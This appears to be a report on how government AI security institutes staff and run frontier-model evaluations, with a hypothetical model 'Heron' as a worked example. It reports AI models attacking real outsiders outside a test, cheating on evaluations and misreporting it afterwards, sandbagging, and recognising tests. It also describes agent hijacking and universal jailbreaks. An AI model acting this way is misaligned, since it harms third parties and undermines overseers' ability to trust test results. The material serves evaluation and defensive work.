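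Some technical posts are temporary by design. Kratsios wants specialists to come for "tours of duty", and an AI Office contract agent can stay for at most six years. Regularly bringing in people from industry keeps a unit's knowledge current, but it also means that the engineer who knows why one practice network gives odd results will leave, possibly just before Heron's successor arrives. Overlapping terms and good records help, as do a few permanent posts for people who maintain the tests.

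People also leave for reasons managers can influence. Wallich mentions frustration with rigid promotion rules. Researchers need published work to get their next job, so the halt to the American centre's publications in June 2026 probably made its posts less attractive. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre that November but did not say how many people left or why.

### Movement between companies and government

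Governments get much of their best knowledge of AI companies by hiring from them. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. People also move from government to AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army Secretary, to advise its leaders and help its teams understand what national security organisations need, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). A tester who made the same move would take more specific knowledge than Driscoll, who was a political appointee. Someone who has spent two years testing Tarn's model Heron knows which attacks the government tries and which it misses. If Tarn hired that person, it could use this knowledge to make its next model look safer than it is.

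The hope of a job at Tarn could also make a tester more lenient while still in government. This is harder to detect than shares in a former employer, which can show up in the confidential financial disclosure that NIST requires its testers to file within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Federal rules also restrict what people can do after they leave, including advising others on matters they handled in office.

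The Tech Force is looser about shares. Engineers nominated by companies must resign or take unpaid leave, but the programme expects them to keep shares due to them over the coming years. An ethics office may have to examine each conflict as it arises. A tester with Tarn shares should sell them or stay away from Heron and its competitors, since a bad result for a competitor could also raise the value of the shares.

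Recruits from industry can bring conflicts of interest, but excluding them all would be worse. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the American centre's director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reported. His removal may discourage other researchers at AI companies from joining the government. A rule that keeps recruits off their former employer's models for a fixed period deals with the conflict and still lets the government use what they know about other companies' models.

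### Experts on call

Even a well-run unit won't have all the experts it needs in an emergency. *Surge capacity* means outside experts whom a government has vetted in advance and can call in within days. The November 2025 report argues that the US government has too few AI security specialists and no way to bring in outside ones fast enough. It describes seven possible crises, including AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and the misuse of a model to design a biological agent. The report relies partly on interviews and covers only US citizens. The government has no complete list of its cleared AI specialists, so nobody knows exactly how large the shortage is.

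The report rejects a permanent staff of hundreds because paying them industry rates would cost too much and their knowledge would go out of date. The cost objection is weaker if they accept government pay. At the $300,000 per person used above, 300 people would cost $90 million a year, about what AISI spends now. The objection about outdated knowledge is stronger, since the people who know the newest models best are mostly the ones building them.

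The Institute for Law & AI compares three existing routes for bringing such people in.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Usual time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | The government, the lender or both | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Nobody from a company; the lender can end the loan at any time |
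| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | The government, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | Possibly short, but internal reviews can slow it | Experts may not do the regular staff's work or cover shortages |
| Schedule A | Mostly anyone, depending on the category | The government, on its normal scale | Weeks or months | No sharing of costs; some categories allow only a limited number of days |

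Suppose criminals use Heron to attack hospitals on a Friday, and the government wants three people by Monday: a researcher at a non-profit, an engineer at one of Tarn's competitors and a hacker who works alone. The first route would admit only the researcher, whose employer might not release them that week. The second would admit all three, but it bars them from filling in during a staff shortage, and the government would be calling them because it is short of staff. Schedule A might work for all of them if somebody had already prepared the paperwork. None could see classified evidence without a clearance, and the engineer would probably own shares in a company that gains if Tarn suffers.

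Most of the report's six recommendations call for doing such work before a crisis begins. Agencies would list the AI specialists they already have and add emergency clauses to contracts with outside organisations. Congress or OPM would create a hiring authority for AI crises, or Congress would open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies. Agencies would speed up clearances and make their standards on drug use more consistent. They would also recruit people who know how to hire AI specialists.

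The sixth and most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. Members would keep their normal jobs, get their clearances in advance, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. The government would class them as "special government employees", a status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules for people who serve only part of the year. According to the report, this is the only one of the six recommendations that might be enough on its own. But a reserve still needs permanent staff to brief its members, give them access to the systems and check their work. Because the conflict-of-interest rules are lighter, the government also needs to choose members' tasks carefully. The competitor's engineer can help the hospitals recover, but shouldn't write the finding on whether Tarn was at fault.

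Seven months later the government adopted part of the idea. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI specialists. It also orders an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. The memorandum doesn't specify how many members the reserve should have, who would pay them, or what should happen to any shares they own. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the reserve has no money from Congress and no basis in law, so the next president could drop it. It wants Congress to create a reserve by statute, with members cleared in advance.

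The memorandum gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to set up the reserve. OPM could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone. A member who applied on 3 October for a first Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence would be unlikely to have it before April 2027.

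## Testing a frontier model, step by step

Even with an engineer, a security specialist and a biologist on staff, a unit still has to turn a minister's worry into something it can measure. The question of whether Heron "is dangerous" is too broad to test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests starting with what a model could do on its own or enable a particular actor to do.

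The Heron team might write: "Given one stolen staff password and $100 of computing, can Heron take control of a small hospital's network with no human help?" The password sets where the attack starts, and the $100 limits how long each attempt can run. Ruling out human help makes the test cheaper, but the test then misses what Heron could do with a criminal guiding it when it gets stuck.

To include that criminal, the team would have to measure *uplift*, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. It might recruit 60 amateurs and give 30 of them Heron and the other 30 only a search engine. Such studies are slow, and the methods are unsettled. The American centre did not publish a first draft of good practice for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 24 November.

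To learn whether Heron would attack a hospital unprompted, the team would have to give it a chance to misbehave without telling it to. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as being at an early stage.

Before the first run, the team should also write down which result would change the minister's decision. If everyone has agreed to warn the hospitals if the count reaches 20 networks out of 40, it will be harder to dismiss a result of 22 as too few.

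### What to settle with the developer

The unit first has to know which version of Heron it is getting. About a month after AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it tested a newer version with the same name. The newer version did better and was the first model to complete a practice network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An agreement with Tarn should therefore name the exact version and require Tarn to report any later change.

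Testers should also specify which safeguards are active. These come in two layers: developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they surround it with filters and monitoring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American centre compared that Chinese model with American ones. The centre measured capabilities with the American models' surrounding filters off but the trained refusals in place, then tested safeguards on the configurations that the public gets. The capability scores may still be slightly too low, if a model refused a task that it could have done.

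Testers also need to see how a model reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, called a *chain of thought*, but developers often show outsiders only a summary. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of part of a study of cheating.

The American agreements of May 2026 cover testing before and after release, and allow it in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can join in through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST. Under AISI's memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research on subjects such as monitoring models' reasoning and how AI systems affect people emotionally. This helps AISI invent better tests, but it doesn't replace an agreement on when AISI gets the next model, and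 AISI has no legal power to demand one.

Developers now set conditions too. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that, after the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic began requiring outside testers to use hardened sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) without internet access, monitor every run continuously and confirm whether the tasks can be solved. These rules are sensible, but real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what they can do. A government should be able to negotiate an exception for a test that needs one.

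*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes one more clause, which would require the tester to record the configuration of every run and tell the client if it later finds a fault that affected the results. A government could ask the same of Tarn, which might discover in May that it had supplied the wrong version in March.

### Tasks, and people to compare with

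AISI sorts its short cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 suit someone technical with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* These labels let a tester tell a minister that a model can now solve practitioner-level tasks, which is more informative than a score of 60%.

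For longer attacks, AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Estimating the time costs less than paying experts to measure it. If each of Heron's 40 networks took 20 hours, one expert would need 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to attempt them all. The team could instead pay experts to attempt ten, which would measure how long those take and reveal any that nobody can solve.

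A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the American centre found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Tasks can also be too easy. All five models the centre compared scored 95% or more on its three tests of school-level competition mathematics, so the results reveal little about which is best. Scores ranged from 21% to 57% on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks.

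### Inspect

To run tests like these, a team needs software that gives each task to the model, lets the model use tools and marks the result. AISI says it built Inspect for this and had released it as open source by May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The *dataset* lists the tasks, which for Heron would be the 40 networks. The *solver* sets out how the model works on them. It would give Heron a command line and let it work in steps until it finished or ran out of budget. The *scorer* marks the outcome, in this case by checking whether Heron had found a string of characters hidden on the last machine. Inspect logs every message and command, so a colleague can later see what happened.

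The American centre runs its own evaluations on Inspect and rebuilt ExploitBench to work with it. Two governments that use the same software can exchange tests and check each other's results, although a bug in Inspect could mislead both. AISI says that in June 2026 it published more of the software behind its evaluations in an Engineering Playbook. In the autumn it added Transect, a tool for following an agent's work through a long transcript, which AISI describes as a way to decide what to investigate closely. A new unit can therefore start with free, working software and spend its money on tasks.

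Inspect can run a model's commands inside a sandbox, but somebody still has to decide what the sandbox can reach.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

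AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of the sandbox. It had accepted that risk with weaker models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's thorough disclosure but asks why AISI was running such a test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

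The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic through general network monitoring on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Detection took three days because nobody was watching the evaluation itself. In all the incidents disclosed that summer, detection took at least several days, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

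Part of the cause was a mistake in the prompt that, in some runs, made the agent's task look impossible within the rules. Checking that tasks are solvable would have helped, but other agents had everything they needed and went outside the test anyway.

AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. To test how much this would have helped, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation. They edited the summary of its own progress that Mythos 5 was working from just before the attack, to show that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction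 might have worked better in the original task prompt, but an instruction that fails this often can't replace a block on the network.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

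A sandbox can also be connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic traced the four incidents it had found in its records by September to an outside partner's tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it some. In a similar test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of an invented target.

The Heron team can easily learn from all this. It can download the tools Heron needs beforehand and block everything else. Before running Heron, it can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and check that no invented hospital shares a name with a real one. Someone with the authority to stop a run also has to be on duty, including at weekends, since 25 July was a Saturday.

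### Attempts, budgets and settings

The number of attempts can change a result as much as the choice of model. The tester gave Heron five attempts at each network, and Heron broke into 22 of the 40 at least once. Suppose it got into only 12 on the first attempt. The 22 better describes the risk from a criminal who can keep trying, while the 12 better describes an attack on a hospital that would notice the first failure and lock the intruder out. If Tarn allowed only one attempt per network, its own figure of 9 in 40 should be compared with the 12 rather than the 22, and no longer looks suspiciously low.

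Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which makes models easy to compare but understates what the newest ones can do. It allows 100 million on ranges. At list prices, a full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same dollar budget would therefore buy many more attempts with a cheap model than with an expensive one.

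Small settings also affect scores. The American centre used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The centre first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. The Heron team should reproduce one of Tarn's scores on the first day, because a badly installed model can score low and so look safer than it is.

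### Models that cheat

A model can also pass a test without using the skill being tested. In a December 2025 study, CAISI searched its own logs for such cases and found models that looked up solutions to hacking challenges on the internet, crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and added code that worked only for the test. CAISI sorts these cases into *solution contamination*, where a model obtains the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the automatic marking. If Heron had got into three of its 22 networks by finding an answer file that an engineer had left on the server, the tester should report 19 successes.

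The centre had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how staff gave each reviewer a list of known ways to cheat on a test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a category for any new kind. Spot checks by people might miss rare cheating, but AI reviewers can also make mistakes.

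AISI therefore checked its AI monitor against cases that people had already identified, but it still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models didn't do so consistently more often. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

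AISI also has people review the transcripts behind the capability results it publishes, and it believes that cheating has not inflated those results. It can't be certain, because successful cheating would go undetected. The review takes time that a team may not have before a release, and in the worst case it ends with no usable result. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

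Transcripts can also show that a model scored too low because too little work went into the set-up, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls under-elicitation. If Heron failed on six networks because its command line froze, the team has to repair the command line and run those networks again.

### Models that suspect a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have shown that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. The clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. In April, AISI described an open-source agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox and inferred who one of its operators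 was.

A model that suspects it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or might behave better than it would in normal use. O'Brien covers both. The second possibility has already made one set of government results hard to interpret.

After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an opportunity to attack somebody outside the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did so in 1% or fewer. But those newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. The newer models may have become better behaved or just better at recognising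 tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. The figure for Astra is doubtful for a different reason, because in 89% of samples it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic reported that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

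One response is to make tests more realistic, which AISI is trying to do. Another is to get access to a model's internal workings, where suspicion of a test may be detectable even if it doesn't appear in the model's written output. This access will probably become more necessary, since Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have noticed a test.

Until these methods improve, testers should give bad behaviour more weight than good. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack as important evidence even if the model had said its target was simulated, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real person in July. If Heron behaves well in a test it has recognised, the minister learns much less.

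### What 12 out of 40 can tell a minister

Twelve first-attempt successes in 40 is a rate of 30%. The 40 networks are a sample of the hospital networks that Heron might attack, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 16% to 44%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives about 18% to 45%. The tester should report that range along with the 30%, because a minister who hears only "30%" may think that Heron has got worse if the next test gives 25%.

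Comparing two models takes far more data. Suppose that Heron's true rate is 40% and its predecessor's is 30%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Statisticians call that chance the *power* of a test. The number of trials needed for each model is

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356

where 0.35 is the average of the two rates and 0.1 the difference between them. That makes 712 trials in all. With 40 per model, the team could reliably tell 30% only from about 60%. Even the gap between Heron's 22 networks and its predecessor's 13 is borderline if one treats the two results as separate samples.

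The 356 trials also have to be independent. Repeated attempts on one network are not, because if Heron fails on a network once, it will probably fail on it again. If results on the same network have a correlation of 0.5, then 200 attempts spread evenly over 40 networks are equivalent to about 67 independent trials, because 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67. More attempts on the same networks would add little, since at that correlation 40 networks can never be equivalent to more than 80 independent trials.

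How much this matters depends on what the minister wants to know. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes February 2026 guidance that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated attempts are enough to measure Heron's performance on these 40 networks, but the team needs more networks to estimate precisely how it would perform on hospital networks in general.

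It can save some trials by testing both models on the same networks, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. Suppose Heron alone succeeds on 15% of the networks and its predecessor alone succeeds on 5%. About 155 shared networks would then be enough.

The American centre combines the results of many tests in one statistical model so that it can compare AI models tested on different sets of tasks. The method, *item response theory*, comes from school examinations. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The centre reports ability on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task 30% of the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 81% of the time. The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is convenient but rough,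 since a model may be good at finding flaws and poor at long attacks.

### Four people and 30 days

Suppose Tarn had allowed 30 days with Heron instead of ten, and the team has four people. The team could afford the computing, since 712 runs at $85 each would cost about $60,000. But it has only 40 networks, and 356 independent trials would need 316 more. If one person takes two days to build a network, building them would occupy all four people for 158 working days.

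So the team can't promise to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and it should tell the minister this at the start. It can look for a large jump and record how many steps of each attack Heron completed, as AISI does with its ranges, because a run that failed at step 30 and one that failed at step 3 would otherwise count the same.

Much of the work doesn't need Heron. Before the 30 days begin, the team can build the networks, pay experts to attempt ten of them and test Heron's predecessor.

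| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Confirm the version, reproduce one of Tarn's published scores, check the sandbox and rehearse on two networks |
| 4–12 | Run Heron five times on each of the 40 networks, with somebody watching |
| 6–20 | Screen all 200 transcripts with AI reviewers; read the successes and a sample of the failures |
| 15–23 | Try to get past the safeguards on the version the public will get |
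| 21–24 | Repeat runs that a fault in the test had spoiled |
| 25–30 | Write up the results, let Tarn check for factual errors and deliver the report |

Reading the transcripts takes longer than running the tests. If 60 of the 200 runs succeed and the team reads all of those and a fifth of the failures, it has 88 transcripts to read. At two hours each, that is 176 hours, or more than a working week for all four people. If time runs short, the team should first cut the number of attempts per network, because it would learn nearly as much about hospitals in general from three attempts at each of the 40 networks as from five.

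An experienced team can test a model much faster. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April.

### Three government evaluations from 2026

In the summer AISI estimated how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It gave GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and a series of older closed models five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, and generally ten runs on The Last Ones. It then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before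 it. AISI therefore estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The estimate runs from the result of one kind of test to the result of the other, with no statistical margin of error, and it fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI also treats the cyber range result as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges, and warns that the gap may change. The comparison doesn't show how soon open models will match the much stronger Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A hospital may have only months to prepare between the day a closed model can carry out a new attack and the day anyone can download a model that can do the same.

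The American centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, a month after the model's release. (The centre's halt in publishing was only partial, as it also released a joint assessment with AISI that month and the draft on uplift in November.) The centre used different tasks from AISI but found, as AISI did with its short tasks, that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

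In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks and had no stated malicious purpose. Refusals offer limited protection anyway, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. That error is small for a test of only 41 browser flaws, probably because it covers variation between runs on those flaws and not how GLM-5.2 would do on others. A week later, the joint assessment gave the same model 24% on the same test without explaining the change, which could be due to different settings. Whatever the cause, the standard error understates the full uncertainty in the score.

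The joint assessment tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two governments published it on 23 July, a week after K3's release and before the planned release of its weights. The hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they relied on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but in none of the 41 tasks did it achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

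In one of its ten attempts, K3 completed the whole attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. One success is enough to show that, but it is a poor guide to how often K3 would succeed, since the 95% confidence interval for one success in ten attempts is about 2% to 40%. The Last Ones also has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path its designers know exists, so K3's success rate against a hospital with a competent security team should be lower.

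## Getting test results used

The Heron team finishes with a count of 22 networks out of 40 and a prompt that gets past the public version's refusals. These results protect hospitals only if someone acts on them. Tarn can repair the safeguards, the minister can warn hospitals, and researchers, companies and other governments can use what the team publishes.

These people need different documents at different times. Tarn's engineers need the exact prompt, the version number and the transcripts on the day the tester finds the problem. The minister needs a page with the result, its margin of error and the decision it bears on, early enough to act before the release. Outsiders can wait a few weeks, and they need enough detail about the method to judge the result, but not the prompt.

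### Faults that OpenAI fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025, and several were to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the two governments' testers found and how the company responded.

CAISI studied OpenAI's agent before release and attacked the released version in July. It found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless because other protections would block an attack. Then they combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the whole attack worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately,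 and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix was fast partly because OpenAI runs the product itself, so one repair protects every user.

AISI's work took longer, from May to August. It tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some refusals removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after AISI's attacks, and AISI then attacked the stronger versions.

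AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI closed gaps that had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation, retrained some of the classifiers that detect them, and changed how it enforced its rules. OpenAI made some of these changes before release. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI's engineers deployed fixes before the launch.

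It is harder to say who confirmed that the repairs worked. OpenAI wrote the account, including the report that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could judge this because it kept attacking the repaired versions. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI, which had switched off bans for AISI, would probably have banned ordinary users before they finished. OpenAI doesn't mention CAISI retesting the two flaws it had found.

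A testing agreement should therefore include a retest. The Heron team would try its prompt and several variations on the repaired version, because Tarn might have blocked one wording without fixing the weakness. It should test again after Tarn next retrains the model. As Transformer noted, developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that AISI found, so this reporting continued into 2026. But developers have not always repaired the weaknesses they list.

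Repairs of this kind come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They published this result on 23 July 2026, which left Moonshot at most four days to change the model before releasing the weights, as it planned to do by 27 July.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

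A warning needs to reach someone who can act on it. AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the prime minister about the risks of AI companies using their models to build the next ones, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026.

The business outlet Inc. Russia (2026) gives the fullest press account of their argument. In August, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work a day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a model develop another entirely on its own. But if the trend continued, AI progress could speed up considerably in 2027 and might lead to *recursive self-improvement*,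 in which an AI system builds a stronger one, which then builds the next.

The directors thought partial automation was dangerous too. Once models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies have to use other models to check the work, and mistakes those models miss can affect the next generation of models. Governments may find out late, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some.

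The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a weaker claim than predicting that the techniques will fail. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

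Much of the evidence came from the developers' own estimates, and AISI can't easily check figures about work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI's own measurements are mostly about other things, such as hacking. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The first rate makes tasks nearly three times as long after a year, and the second makes them more than five times as long. These figures don't measure whether a model can do AI research, so on its main subject the letter was closer to an adviser's judgement than to a test result.

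### What Burnham did, and why

On 30 November Burnham quoted the letter at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the House of Commons' select committees, and AISI published it that afternoon at his request. Later that day Downing Street published a second letter, from the Prime Minister to the committee (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The warning went from a Sunday letter to a Monday hearing, which is unusually quick. AISI probably expected the letter to be published when it wrote it, since 10 Downing Street mentions conversations between Burnham and AISI over the preceding days.

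But Burnham had another reason to act. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was continuing. His announcements on 30 November responded to both the attack and AISI's warning.

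| Announcement | Likeliest cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | AISI's warning | Its aims include human control of AI and independent checks on developers, which have little to do with the attack |
| Draft international standards from AISI | AISI's own plans | AISI was already preparing voluntary standards for developers |
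| A cabinet committee on AI | Both | It will deal with AI's opportunities and its risks |
| An investigation of the attack, a DWP review and a review of every department's cyber defences | The attack | All three concern government computer systems |
| A review of whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's rules should cover government services | The attack | The Bill is older, but the attack hit a government service |
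| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Neither | The money was already in the Budget |

The letter can't have caused everything that looks like a response to it. Burnham phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, though he may have called because of what AISI had already told him.

Burnham's views had also been changing for months. In the summer, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for the incoming Prime Minister. By September, Burnham was acknowledging in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly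 exercised". That seems right, since the attack alone would probably have led to little more than better cyber defences, and the letter alone might have had to wait for a less busy week.

Burnham has asked developers to be transparent, but they still have no new duties. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The warning is so uncertain that it gives little support for a ban, but it is a good reason to demand better evidence. Ministers could start by requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and to let AISI check the figures.

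### The halt to American publications

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order that set up a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order (the article also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

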